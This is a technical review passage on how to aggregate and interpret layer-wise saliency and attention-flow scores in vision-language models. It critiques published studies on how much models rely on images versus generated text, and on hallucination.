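| Group | Tokens | Sum | Mean per token | Share of the layer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 576 | 0.288 | 0.0005 | 36% |
| Generated context | 80 | 0.120 | 0.0015 | 15% |
| Sentence | 20 | 0.040 | 0.0020 | 5% |
| Template | 44 | 0.352 | 0.0080 | 44% |

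If we exclude the template, the sum ranks the image first, then the context, then the sentence, and the mean reverses that order. Two papers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same scores if one reported the sum and the other reported the mean as "the information flow from each source."

The sum measures a whole source, so it comes closest to answering where the label came from. If the scores keep their signs, the sum is a first-order estimate of what would happen if the target position's attention to every token in the group dropped to zero in that layer. However, the saliency matrix contains absolute values, and noise alone can give a large group a large sum. Suppose each image token's score is 0.0005 in size but positive or negative at random. The absolute values still add up to 0.288, but the signed scores would typically add up to only about 0.012, which is $\sqrt{576}\times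 0.0005$. If the context's scores all have the same sign, its signed sum is still 0.120 in size, ten times the image's. The signed sum is therefore worth reporting as well.

The mean describes a typical token and shows where information is concentrated, but it depends on how finely the model divides a source. If an encoder split every image patch into four tokens that shared the patch's score equally, the photo would contribute the same amount and the image's sum would stay at 0.288, but its mean would fall to a quarter of its previous value.

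*When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows this dependence in experiments that use attention weights without gradients. The researchers divided the mean attention per text token by the mean attention per non-text token. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, this ratio was 15.63 in the last two layers. They then removed 90 per cent of the image tokens, keeping those with the most attention in the vision encoder. The ratio fell to 3.46, but accuracy hardly changed, going from 33.2 to 33.7 per cent. Removing 90 per cent at random gave nearly the same ratio, 3.49, but lowered accuracy to 30.3 per cent. So the ratio changed with the number of image tokens, whether or not the useful ones were kept.

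Adding tokens has the opposite effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated the audio input to Qwen2-Audio ten times, the ratio in the last two layers rose from 1.16 to 8.70, although the copies added no new information. In a single head, exact copies with unchanged attention scores would not change the ratio, because the softmax would lower every weight by the same factor. Averaging over heads may explain part of the rise, because heads that attend mostly to audio spread their attention over ten times as many tokens, while the weights in heads that attend mostly to text barely change.

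The sum and the mean also conflict in real models. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wu and colleagues found that the 3,584 image tokens received 54.4 per cent of the attention and about 119 text tokens received the rest. Each text token still received 33 times as much attention as each image token on average.

Both measures can mislead when a group contains *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little relevant content. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs. After the second layer, the system prompt received 85 per cent of all attention and 472 times as much per token as the image. With the group sizes given above for this model, the system prompt's total would be about 29 times the image's. The system prompt is the same for every input, so it cannot explain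 why two posts get different labels. Merging it with the sentence into one "text" group would make the sentence look dominant.

Sinks also occur among image tokens. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), a study of models that process sound and video, found that the last position's attention to video rose sharply at layer 31. The rise came from a few tokens, usually the first in each frame, and no audio or visual information reached the prediction through those late layers. Reporting the share of a group's sum that comes from its five highest-scoring tokens would reveal this kind of concentration. Saliency scores may be less prone to it than attention weights, since a sink with no effect on the label has a gradient near zero, but the check takes almost no extra computation.

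A group's share is its sum divided by the layer's total, so within a layer the share ranks the groups in the same order as the sum. The share also depends on what the total includes. Leaving the template out of the total raises the image's share in the example from 36 to 64 per cent and the context's from 15 to 27. Dividing a group's share of the score by its share of the tokens gives 0.45 for the image, 1.35 for the context and 1.8 for the sentence. Wu and colleagues use this ratio for attention and call it the Attention Efficiency Index. It equals the group's mean divided by the mean over all tokens, so it ranks the groups in the same order as the mean.

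Another drawback of shares is that one can fall merely because another rises. *METER* reports five flows for Qwen3-4B on text-only causal questions, as shares that add up to 1. On counterfactual questions, the flow from the question to the option that the model selected was 0.267 for right answers and 0.228 for wrong ones. The researchers suggest that errors may involve too little use of the question. But the flow from the selected option to the target position was higher for wrong answers, at 0.545 compared with 0.507. If the other four shares shrank in proportion to offset that rise, the question's share would drop from 0.267 to about 0.246, which is roughly half of the fall. The shares are also calculated from the mean flow per token pair, so the remaining pairs account for only about 4 per cent even though they make up most of the matrix.

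The sum should be the main figure for comparing a context with an image, with the mean as a supplement. Reporting the token counts lets readers convert between them.

### An image score of 0.03 per cent

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, reported a gap between image and text far larger than the one in the example. They computed saliency matrices for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on two sets of questions about images, A-OKVQA and Sci-VQA. For each layer, they defined one measure each for the system prompt, the image and the instruction, which is the text after the image. The image measure adds up the scores of all pairs in which some position reads an image token, and divides by the number of image tokens:

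$$\frac{1}{576}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}}\;\sum_{k\ge j} I_l(k,j),$$

where $k$ is the reading position. The other two have the same form. Instruction tokens had the greatest influence, and the paper's introduction puts the importance of image tokens at 0.03 per cent of that of instruction tokens, without naming a layer or dataset.

Because each measure divides by the number of source tokens, it puts large groups at a disadvantage. A diagram by Yin and colleagues gives the group sizes as 35 system tokens, 576 image tokens and 135 text tokens. The ratio of the sums is therefore

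$$0.0003\times\frac{576}{135}\approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13 per cent. An instruction token scores about 3,300 times as high as an image token, and the instruction as a whole scores about 780 times as high as the image as a whole. Group size explains a factor of 4.3, which is about 18 per cent of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The paper's text describes the image tokens as nearly twice as numerous as the other two groups combined, which contradicts the diagram, where they are more than three times as numerous. Taking the text at its word would lower the factor to about 2.3, so group size would explain even less.

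The rest of the gap is still hard to interpret as a comparison of sources. The measure adds up what every position reads, not only what the target position reads. On average, more than 400 positions can read an image token and only 68 can read an instruction token, yet the image scored far lower. The instruction group also combines the question with the answer options, the request to reply with a letter and, presumably, the final "ASSISTANT:". Similar lead-in words dominated many of the layers in the scene-safety study, so some of the 780 may come from the template.

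Yin and colleagues also compared the flow from image tokens to the instruction with the flow among image tokens. The flow to the instruction was much larger in layers 1 to 3, but the flow among image tokens was larger in layers 8 to 16. They took this to mean that the image first passes most of its information to the text, and the image tokens then combine the remaining information among themselves.

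The printed formula for the image-to-instruction flow has the same index error as the one in *WisdoM*. In the paper's notation, $I_l(i,j)$ is the flow from token $j$ to token $i$, but the formula sums the entries where $i$ is an image position and $j$ an instruction position, which gives the flow from the instruction to the image. These entries are all zero because the image comes before the question in the paper's prompts, so the code presumably uses the opposite order. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* reverses its pairs in the same way, which would make its "visual-to-text" flow run from text to image.

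Normalization also affects the layer at which the two flows cross. Both measures divide a total score by 576, but there are 166,176 possible pairs among image tokens, including each token with itself, and 77,760 from image tokens to instruction tokens. When the two measures are equal, the average image-to-instruction pair therefore scores more than twice as high as the average pair of image tokens. Dividing each total by its number of pairs instead would move the crossing to a deeper layer.

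To test the early part of their account, Yin and colleagues set the attention weights from instruction tokens to image tokens to zero in LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They measured the effect in the same two ways as Wang and colleagues did in their isolation test on GPT2-XL. Blocking the first five layers changed the output considerably, and the effect diminished in deeper layers. Blocking attention from randomly chosen tokens to the image had little effect. The image can therefore clearly affect the answer even with a score of 0.03 per cent, partly because text tokens carry image information onward.

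The test of the deeper layers is weaker. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5, the researchers separately blocked attention among image tokens and attention from the instruction to the image, then took the logarithm of the ratio of the first change in output to the second. The result was about −0.5 in shallow layers and approached 1.2 in deeper ones. If the logarithm is natural, blocking attention among image tokens in the deeper layers had up to 3.3 times the effect of blocking attention from the instruction to the image. But according to the paper's supplement, blocking attention among image tokens has minimal impact on predictions in those layers, so the 3.3 is a ratio between two small effects.

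Their pruning experiment is more informative about the mean. It removed half of the image tokens after layer 2 and three quarters of the remainder after layer 8. The smaller model's accuracy on A-OKVQA was 76.6 per cent before pruning and 77.2 per cent after. An eighth of the image tokens was enough for the later layers, so a mean over all 576 would include many the model does not need.

*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* reports a similar measurement, averaged over pairs of tokens, on 500 samples from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object appears in a photo. Flow from the image was low across the layers and flow from the system prompt was abnormally high, which the researchers interpret as a sign of impaired visual alignment. Another experiment in the paper shows why neither score measures reliance. The researchers had a model describe photos and counted the descriptions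 that mentioned an absent object. Switching off the four heads that attended most to the image raised the share of these descriptions from 20 to 46 per cent, while switching off the four that attended most to the system prompt left it at 20 per cent.

### Combining layers

Scores from all layers estimate changes in the same loss or logit difference, so they have the same units. However, they are not additive, because a sum over layers would count information twice if it passes from the image to the context in layer 3 and from the context to the target position in layer 20. A plot with one point per layer avoids this problem, and single-number summaries should only be given alongside it.

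Averaging shares over layers gives every layer the same weight, however small its total. Suppose the table above describes one layer, and another has a total of 0.020, with 5 per cent from the image and 80 per cent from the context. The average shares are 20.5 per cent for the image and 47.5 per cent for the context. Adding up the scores across both layers before computing the shares gives 35 per cent for the image and 17 per cent for the context. Averaging therefore ranks the context above the image because of a layer whose total is a fortieth of the other's.

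*GLIMPSE* weights each layer by the size of its gradients and by a prior that depends on depth. Such a prior may help produce a single map of important regions, but it is an assumption about which layers are important. An analysis of the depth at which the context or the image matters should therefore leave out the prior.

Layer ranges need numbers, because papers use the same words for different layers. Chen and colleagues call everything after layer 2 "deep", whereas Yin and colleagues use the word for layers 8 to 16 in their comparison of flows. Wu and colleagues report only the first two, middle two and last two layers, which could miss a peak in between. Plotting against relative depth makes curves easier to compare across models with different numbers of layers.

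### Averaging over posts

Raw scores based on the loss give uncertain predictions more weight. With two labels, the gradient of the loss is proportional to one minus the probability of the label. All else being equal, a post with a probability of 0.82 counts 18 times as much in the average as one with 0.99. Using the logit difference instead of the loss removes this weighting. Computing shares for each post before averaging also removes it, but brings back the other drawbacks of shares.

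The order of dividing and averaging also matters. The ratio of 33 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes from computing attention per token for each sample and then averaging. Dividing the average totals reported by Wu and colleagues by their average token counts gives about 25. Generated contexts vary a lot in length, so a similar discrepancy is likely in a two-stage system. Plotting the sum of the context's token scores against its length would show whether long explanations account for the result.

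A confidence interval should treat posts as the independent units, since the tokens, heads and layers within a post are not independent. One way to compute the interval is to take the difference between the context's and the image's scores for each post, resample the posts with replacement a few thousand times, average the differences in each resample, and use the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of those averages. Separate intervals for the two sources are less useful, because both scores come from the same posts and may rise and fall together.

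If several items share an image, the analyst should resample images rather than individual items. POPE, for example, asks six questions about each image. If the scores for questions about the same image had a correlation of 0.5, 500 questions would provide only about as much information as 143 independent ones. If a plot shows a separate 95 per cent interval for each of 40 layers, about two of those intervals will miss their true values on average.

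Intervals are especially important for small subgroups. For questions about causes stated in a text, *METER* reports a flow from the relevant evidence to the selected option of 0.169 for correct answers and 0.125 for wrong ones, but it gives no interval. The analysis used 500 prompts, and Qwen3-4B answered 87 per cent of questions of this type correctly. The figure for wrong answers therefore comes from about 65 prompts if all 500 were of this type, or about 20 if the sample was spread evenly over the benchmark's three types.

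### Comparing with random groups

Comparing each source with random sets of the same number of tokens shows whether it scores higher than its size alone would explain. In the example, the image, context and sentence have 676 tokens in total, with scores that sum to 0.448. A random set of 80 of these tokens has an expected sum of 0.053, and the context's score of 0.120 is 2.3 times as high. The sentence scores about three times as much as expected for 20 random tokens, while the image's 0.288 is below the 0.382 expected for 576. How often chance alone produces a sum as high as the context's can be estimated by drawing 1,000 random sets for each post and averaging over posts in the same way as for the real groups.

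Because the random sets are the same size as the context, this test compares mean scores per token. A context that scores higher than random sets of 80 tokens may still contribute less in total than the image, as it does here. The random sets also consist mostly of image tokens, about 68 out of 80, so the control largely compares the context with scattered patches of the photo. Drawing runs of neighbouring positions instead preserves the similarity between adjacent tokens, which makes the random sums vary more and the test stricter. Neither version corrects for the context's position near the end of the prompt. Replacing the context with irrelevant text of the same length would correct for it, but this changes the input.

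## What published measurements found about generated text and images

Few researchers have computed layer-wise saliency for a vision-language model that also reads generated text. They differ in which text they scored and where the measured flow ends. After *WisdoM*, the measurement closest to the two-stage procedure is in *Visual Thoughts*, a study of models that answer multiple-choice questions about images.

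### A description between the image and the answer

In the study's first stage, a model received an image, a question and the answer options, and wrote a caption suited to the question. In the second stage, the same model received the same inputs plus the caption, reasoned step by step and then answered with the letter of an option. With captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy over nine tasks rose from 34.36 to 38.58 per cent. The gain was 9.2 points on questions about where objects are, but 0.5 points on a task that involves deleting parts of an image. GPT-4o improved from 56.83 to 61.64 per cent.

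In the baseline, the model was also prompted to reason step by step, but was told to avoid visual descriptions. If it had been free to describe the image as it reasoned, it might have closed part of the gap without a separate first stage.

Human annotators rated 100 cases for how well the generated material matched the image and how clearly it expressed the logic needed to answer the question. Answer accuracy had almost no correlation with the match ratings (below 0.15) but a strong one with the clarity ratings (above 0.8). If this holds for captions in label prediction, a clear but inaccurate caption could strongly influence the prediction. However, the ratings used only three levels, and the match ratings would show little correlation with answer accuracy if most of the material matched the image well enough.

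The researchers picked one question at random from ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions, and measured attention from the last token to the image and to the generated description in each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Without a description, attention to the image dropped sharply after layer 12 of 32, to nearly zero. With a description, the image received less attention, while attention to the description was about the same in later layers as in early ones. Because this test used only one question, it doesn't show how typical the pattern is.

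The attention-blocking result also comes from one question, which the model got wrong without a description and right with one. When the link between question and description was blocked in the layers before layer 19, the model no longer gave the right answer, while blocking the image made no difference. The researchers conclude that the question retrieves visual information from the description. But in their printed prompt the question comes before the description, and tokens cannot attend to later tokens. Either this example used a different order, or the blocked link was the one through which the description tokens attended to the question, in which case the result would not show that the question retrieves anything.

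The saliency scores use the formula from *Label Words are Anchors*. The flow to the reasoning was far stronger from the description than from the image, and most of the image's flow went to the description. The researchers infer that nearly all the image's information reaches deeper reasoning through the description.

There are several reasons to doubt that inference. The second-stage prompt includes an instruction to avoid adding visual descriptions during reasoning, which may itself weaken the flow from the image. The researchers do not state how many questions they scored or how they combined the token pairs. If they took a mean per pair, the result would favour a short caption over the 576 image tokens. The two strong flows also need not form one path. A caption that reads "the left apple is larger" supplies that fact to the reasoning whether or not the caption's tokens attend to the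 image again in the second stage.

The flow also ends at the reasoning text the model writes before answering, not at the target position. When a system reasons before it predicts a label, that reasoning is another generated source and needs its own token group.

### Text summaries in place of example images

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) made earlier use of the score in *Visual In-Context Learning for Large Vision-Language Models*, with generated text about other images. They gave models a few labelled examples followed by a new image to classify, and replaced each example image with a summary that the model had written from the image, the question and the correct answer. On EmoSet, a collection of photos in eight emotion classes, LLaVA-7B's accuracy was 23 per cent without examples, 32 per cent with example images and 69 per cent with summaries.

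The layer curves for EmoSet resemble those of the 2023 study. The flow from the preceding text to the label words was strong in shallow layers and then fell, while the flow from the label words to the target position grew with depth. The flow from the new image to the target position was noticeable in early layers and faded in later ones.

Zhou and colleagues cite the 2023 study for their method but use a different formula. They take absolute values before summing over heads and, as in *WisdoM*, print a transposed attention matrix without the sign for elementwise multiplication. They describe one score as the flow from the image summaries to the label words, but its definition covers every token before each label word, including the instruction and earlier examples. They describe another as the flow from the label words to the input image, but its definition pairs the target position with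 the image. That definition contains a single pair, although an image takes up many tokens, so the score could be a sum, a mean or something else.

None of the flows they measured goes directly from the summaries to the target position, so the curves cannot show whether the model relies more on the summaries or on the new image. A test with altered labels gives more direct evidence of influence. The researchers reassigned the labels of some classes in the examples and counted how often the model gave the reassigned label. On the Emotion6 dataset, it did so in 77 per cent of cases with summaries, 57 per cent with example images and 10 per cent without examples. However, the model may have copied the label words without using much of the rest of the summaries.

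### Earlier output and hallucinated words

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, scored the text that a model is still writing. They asked how strongly each new token depends on the output before it, and whether hallucinated tokens differ in this. With $A_{h,l}$ and $G_{h,l}$ as before, their score for layer $l$ is

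$$\bar S_l=\frac{\sum_h |A_{h,l}\odot G_{h,l}|}{\bigl\|\sum_h |A_{h,l}\odot G_{h,l}|\bigr\|_2}.$$

Dividing by the norm puts all layers on a common scale but discards information about which layers matter more for the prediction. The paper's appendix gives a second version that takes the absolute value after summing over heads and does not normalize.

For each of about 12,000 tokens from three models, the researchers measured the saliency of the output token immediately before it. This averaged 0.472 for correct tokens and 0.193 for hallucinated ones in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 0.664 and 0.355 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and 0.508 and 0.224 in InternVL-7B. When they sorted the tokens into ten bins by score, hallucinated tokens made up 68 to 76 per cent of the lowest bin and 18 to 28 per cent of the highest.

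These figures are hard to reconcile. For LLaVA, the highest bin starts more than eight standard deviations above the mean of the hallucinated tokens, so it should contain almost none of them unless the distribution has a very long tail. The scale is also puzzling. If the norm is the usual root of the sum of squares, an average of 0.664 means that a single pair accounts for at least 44 per cent of the squared total of a very large matrix. The published scores were probably rescaled further.

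Zhang and colleagues used the finding to build two interventions. The first, a filter, scores each candidate token by the average saliency of earlier output in selected middle-to-deep layers. It accepts a candidate whose score is at least 0.6 times the recent average, and chooses the highest-scoring candidate if none passes. The second, reinforcement, multiplies the attention weights on the most recent output tokens by $1+\beta$, with $\beta$ set to 0.15 for LLaVA and 0.20 for Qwen2-VL.

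They tested both on image descriptions and on POPE's yes-or-no questions. For descriptions, they used CHAIR-S, the percentage of descriptions that mention an object not in the image, and CHAIR-I, the percentage of mentioned objects that are not in the image.

| Model | Intervention | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | POPE F1 | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 48.0 | 13.9 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
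| | Reinforcement | 38.4 | 10.2 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| | Filter | 36.5 | 9.0 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| | Both | 35.6 | 8.2 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 25.0 | 7.3 | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| | Reinforcement | 23.5 | 6.8 | 87.5 | 88.2 |
| | Filter | 20.5 | 5.6 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| | Both | 19.3 | 5.1 | 88.0 | 89.0 |

The interventions reduce hallucination, but why they do so is less certain. LLaVA's accuracy on the POPE test rose by 3.5 points, even though the first word of an answer has no earlier output to attend to. The definition of "earlier output" may explain the rise, because it covers every position after the image, including the user's question in LLaVA-1.5. Some of the benefit may therefore come from stronger attention to the question.

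The researchers also claim a causal link, based on an experiment in which they lowered the saliency scores of correct tokens. When they cut the scores to a fifth of their original values, CHAIR-S rose from 35.6 to 56.0. But a saliency score is a measurement, so changing it affects the model only if something acts on the score. The 35.6 was measured with both interventions on, so lowering the scores may simply have disrupted the filter. At 0.4 of the original saliency, CHAIR-S was 47.8, almost exactly the model's 48.0 without any intervention.

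### When it helps to follow generated text

Attention weights show a similar pattern. Zhong, He and colleagues (*AdaIAT*, 2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 10,000 photos, then compared 22,015 tokens for real objects with 9,473 for hallucinated ones. In the middle layers, the real-object tokens typically gave each earlier output token 1.5 to 2.5 times as much attention as the hallucinated-object tokens did. For image tokens, the ratio was between 1 and 1.5.

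Position in the description could produce part of this gap. Zhong and colleagues divide the attention on earlier output by the number of tokens written so far. If that attention totals 0.3 at both the 30th and the 75th token, the mean falls from 0.010 to 0.004, a ratio of 2.5. Hallucinated objects would then score lower if they merely tend to come later. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found that token position and repeated mentions of an object were hidden confounders in studies of attention to the image, and that pooling the tokens made trends reverse or disappear. Repetition could also affect the saliency result, since the second mention of a bus can draw on the first. Zhang and colleagues pooled tokens without matching them on position or repetition.

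Raising attention to earlier output helped in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. The simplest version lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-S from 49.0 to 29.8, while its F1 score for naming the right objects fell only from 77.9 to 76.8. Extending the boost from layers 5–18 to layers 5–31 lowered CHAIR-S to 1.1, but F1 fell to 30.3 and the text became extremely repetitive. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, setting $\beta$ to 1.0 with the filter on reduced LLaVA's POPE accuracy to 57.8 per cent. One sentence in that paper recommends $\beta=1.2$, which is probably a slip for a multiplier of 1.2.

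In these experiments, the earlier output was mostly a correct description of the photo. Words such as "kitchen" and "table" make "chair" more likely, which is usually right. If the earlier text is false, the same dependence spreads the error. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tested models after researchers inserted false statements into their reasoning. The models could use either the image or an equivalent text to correct the statements. On questions about photos, nine of the ten models recovered significantly more often with the text, by 35.5 points on average. Qwen3.5-9B recovered in 40 per cent of cases with the image and 95 per cent with the text.

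Other tests with planted errors had similar results. *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) attributes such failures to "textual inertia", in which erroneous text outweighs visual evidence in the model's reasoning. In *MM-Snowball* (2026) conversations, a question presupposes an object that is not in the picture, and later questions refer to it as "it" or "they". Models tended to stay consistent with the false history, and some drew further conclusions from it.

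A high saliency score on generated context suggests that the label is sensitive to that text, which helps when the text is right. In the running example, the explanation that the street is under water and the false statement that it is dry could receive the same score, so the score alone doesn't show whether the reliance is desirable. To find out, an analyst has to check the context against the image, for instance by scoring posts with accurate and inaccurate contexts separately.

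### Newer models

Recent studies of open models mostly report attention weights, usually during long reasoning. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) examined eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own earlier text kept rising. Attention to the image was concentrated in the intermediate layers.

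They checked this by removing all image tokens partway through the response. For Qwen3-VL-8B on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, removing them after 200 generated tokens lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 71.7 per cent, while removing them after 50 lowered it to 64.6. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B depended on the image for longer on the logic problems of LogicVista, where accuracy fell from 51.6 per cent to 46.0 with removal after 200 tokens and to 27.9 with removal after 50. Attention to the image was therefore already near or past its peak while the model still relied heavily on the image.

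Several other papers report the same decline. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) finds that it follows an initial rise on four benchmarks. *RAVE* (2026) shows it in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one mathematical example. According to *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), reasoning models such as Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking give disproportionate attention to their own reasoning. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that a model can attend to the right region of the image and still describe it wrongly, an error that attention shares cannot detect.

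The decline may not continue to the label. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that smaller models attend to the image only intermittently while reasoning, but their attention to it peaks sharply when they write the answer. Larger models spread their attention to the image more evenly. A measurement that covers only the reasoning, as in *Visual Thoughts*, would miss those peaks.

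Two methods trace influence to the answer. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the attention between image and reasoning by the attention between reasoning and answer, to trace the image's indirect influence through the generated text. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a score that multiplies attention by gradient, computed from the answer the model gave. This score covers only image tokens and is averaged over all layers, so it doesn't show how influence changes from layer to layer or how the image's influence compares with the text's.

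For a label predicted from an image, a sentence and generated context, *WisdoM* appears to be the only published layer-wise saliency measurement. It used LLaVA-v1.5, which is several model generations old. No comparable measurement seems to exist for Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 or any other recent open model, nor for sarcasm detection. The closest measurements each differ from that case in an important way:

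| Work | Generated text | Where the flow ends |
|---|---|---|
| *WisdoM* | Background on the post | Label |
| *Visual Thoughts* | Caption of the image | Reasoning before the answer |
| Zhou and colleagues | Summaries of other images | Label words in the examples, then the target position |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model's output so far | Next token of the output |

Very little evidence therefore supports general claims about how much vision-language models rely on generated context compared with the original input, so anyone who needs to know this for a current model will have to measure it.

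### Reading a layer curve

A layer curve plots an information-flow score against depth, usually with one line per source. An early peak in the flow from the image to the target position suggests that some information from the image reaches that position in the first layers. The residual connection can preserve this information even if the score later falls to zero.

Information that a model collects from an image in its early layers may be of little use. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) measured attention in InternVL2-76B as it described 80 photos. Attention to the image was high in layers 0 to 5, dropped, and rose moderately between layers 20 and 40. Yet the descriptions suffered only slightly when the model could access the image tokens only in the middle layers. The early peak was in attention weights, and a peak in saliency would be better evidence of use.

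An early peak in the flow from the image to the context suggests that visual information is moving into the context tokens, where it is available to the target position later. This would parallel the early flow from example text to label words in the 2023 study.

A late peak shows where the target position gets its information, but not where that information originated. A late peak on the context is equally consistent with a model that does not use the photo and one that moved the photo's content into the context tokens in earlier layers. Peaks in the last few layers need particular care because *VIGOR* (2026) reports that attention matched the relevant visual evidence best at middle-to-late depth and much less well near the final layers.

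The depth at which the image stops mattering varies by model. In the single LLaVA-1.5-7B example from *Visual Thoughts*, attention to the image collapsed after 38 per cent of the layers. Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image tokens from the last layers of the 36-layer Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy on WeMath fell from 72.3 to 70.5 per cent when they removed the tokens from the last ten layers, and to 52.1 per cent when they removed them from the last fifteen. So that model still relied heavily on the image tokens beyond 58 per cent of its depth.

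A crossing, where the context's score rises above the image's, does not necessarily mean that the model has switched from using the image to using the context. The context tokens may have absorbed the image's content first, in which case the image-to-context flow should peak before the crossing. An earlier peak does not prove that this happened, because the target position may simply use what the context states in words. A crossing can also occur because the image's score falls while the context's stays flat.

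Shares and the normalized score of Zhang and colleagues divide all scores in a layer by the same number. This can move a peak but, for a single post, cannot move a crossing. Dividing each source's score by its token count can move or remove a crossing, though the peaks stay in place. Suppose the photo's summed scores in layers 5, 12 and 20 are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01, and the explanation's are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.15. The sums cross at layer 12. If each sum is divided by its token count, 576 for the photo and 24 for the explanation, the explanation scores higher in all three layers and there is no crossing.

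## Why a low image score does not show that the image is unused

The image score in the target row measures only the direct influence of the image tokens on the target position. The photo of the flooded street can also change the label through two indirect paths, but the target row counts the influence of both as coming from text.

### Two indirect paths

The first path is within the second-stage run, where image information passes to a word in the explanation, such as "water", and then to the target position. The resulting saliency counts towards the context's score, or towards the sentence's score if the information passed through a word in the sentence instead.

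In the second path, the image influences the explanation written in the first stage, which in turn influences the second-stage output. Second-stage saliency does not measure the image's influence on the explanation. Using the same model for both stages does not change this, because gradients cannot pass through the discrete step of picking each word from the output probabilities.

Other rows of the saliency matrix cover the first path. The entry for "water" attending to an image token reflects the effect of later layers, including the one where the target position attends to "water". Summing the signed products for every text position that attends to the image in a layer therefore estimates the effect of hiding the photo from all the text in that layer. If this sum is large and the target row contributes little to it, the photo probably affects the label through other tokens.

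### Three effects of changing the photo

Write $c_v$ for the explanation that the first stage writes for the flood photo $v$, and $c_{v'}$ for the one it writes for the park photo $v'$. Suppose the four possible second-stage runs give these logit differences:

| | Explanation written for the flood photo | Explanation written for the park photo |
|---|---|---|
| Flood photo | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Park photo | 1.2 | −1.3 |

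Three comparisons with the original run are useful:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct effect}&=D(v,s,c_v)-D(v',s,c_v)=0.3\\
\text{mediated effect}&=D(v,s,c_v)-D(v,s,c_{v'})=1.9\\
\text{total effect}&=D(v,s,c_v)-D(v',s,c_{v'})=2.8
\end{aligned}$$

The direct effect is $R_v$, the reliance on the image defined earlier. The mediated effect is measured by keeping the photo and replacing only the explanation with the one the first stage would have written for the park. The total effect is measured by changing both, as happens when a user submits a different photo. If the first stage samples its text at random, each effect should be averaged over several explanations.

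*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a total effect as the sum of a direct and an indirect effect. The first two figures here add up to only 2.2, because swapping the photo has an effect of 0.9 instead of 0.3 when the explanation describes a park. The effects add up exactly to the total if the second change is measured with the first already made, as in 1.9 + 0.9.

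The direct effect of swapping the photo includes more than the direct path from the image tokens to the target position. With the explanation's wording fixed, its tokens can still attend to the new photo and carry information from it to the target position. Of the direct effect of 0.3, perhaps 0.05 comes straight from the image tokens, and the rest comes through the sentence and the explanation. Target-row saliency approximates only the 0.05, and it does so one layer at a time and for zeroed attention rather than a swapped photo. The total effect in this example is 56 times as large as the 0.05 and flips the label.

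Effects measured with fixed and with regenerated text can differ widely. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied models that request enlarged crops of an image while they reason. In one test, they replaced a single crop with one from elsewhere in the image, kept the preceding text fixed and immediately measured the model's preference between answers. For Mini-o3 on V\*, a benchmark of fine visual detail, the original crop increased the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival by an average of only 0.063, on a scale from −1 to 1. In another test, they replaced every crop and let the model continue, and accuracy fell from 87.8 to 23.6 per cent.

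The two results are on different scales, and the second test replaced all crops instead of one. Much of the second effect also came from a change in the model's behaviour, since 84.8 per cent of the runs with replaced crops reached the crop limit. Forcing the model to answer at that point recovered only part of the loss.

*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) comes closer to measuring the mediated effect. The researchers took the text that a model called CapImagine wrote before answering and had another model rewrite it to support a wrong conclusion. CapImagine then continued from the rewritten text. They conclude that the text plays a central role in the answer. But a rewrite designed to mislead is a harsher change than substituting an explanation of a different photo, so this test would tend to overstate the mediated effect.

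### What attention blocking found

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for the path information takes within a run, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used six types of question from GQA, a set of questions about photos, with about 920 examples of each type that most of their models answered correctly. For each of LLaVA-1.5-13B's 40 layers, they blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in a nine-layer window and recorded the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

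Blocking the last position from attending to the image had a negligible effect for most question types. Blocking it from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30 per cent, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image had the largest effect. It lowered the probability by about 60 per cent on average in layers 0 to 4, and caused a second drop around layer 10, averaging about 21 per cent for four of the six question types.

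Zhang, Yadav and colleagues then split the image tokens into those that showed the objects in the question and those that did not. The first drop came mostly from the tokens that did not show the objects, and the second mostly from those that did. They infer that the question tokens first receive information about the whole scene and then about the relevant details, and that this information reaches the last position later. If so, the target row's image score could be near zero even though cutting the question tokens off from the image removes more than half of the answer's probability.

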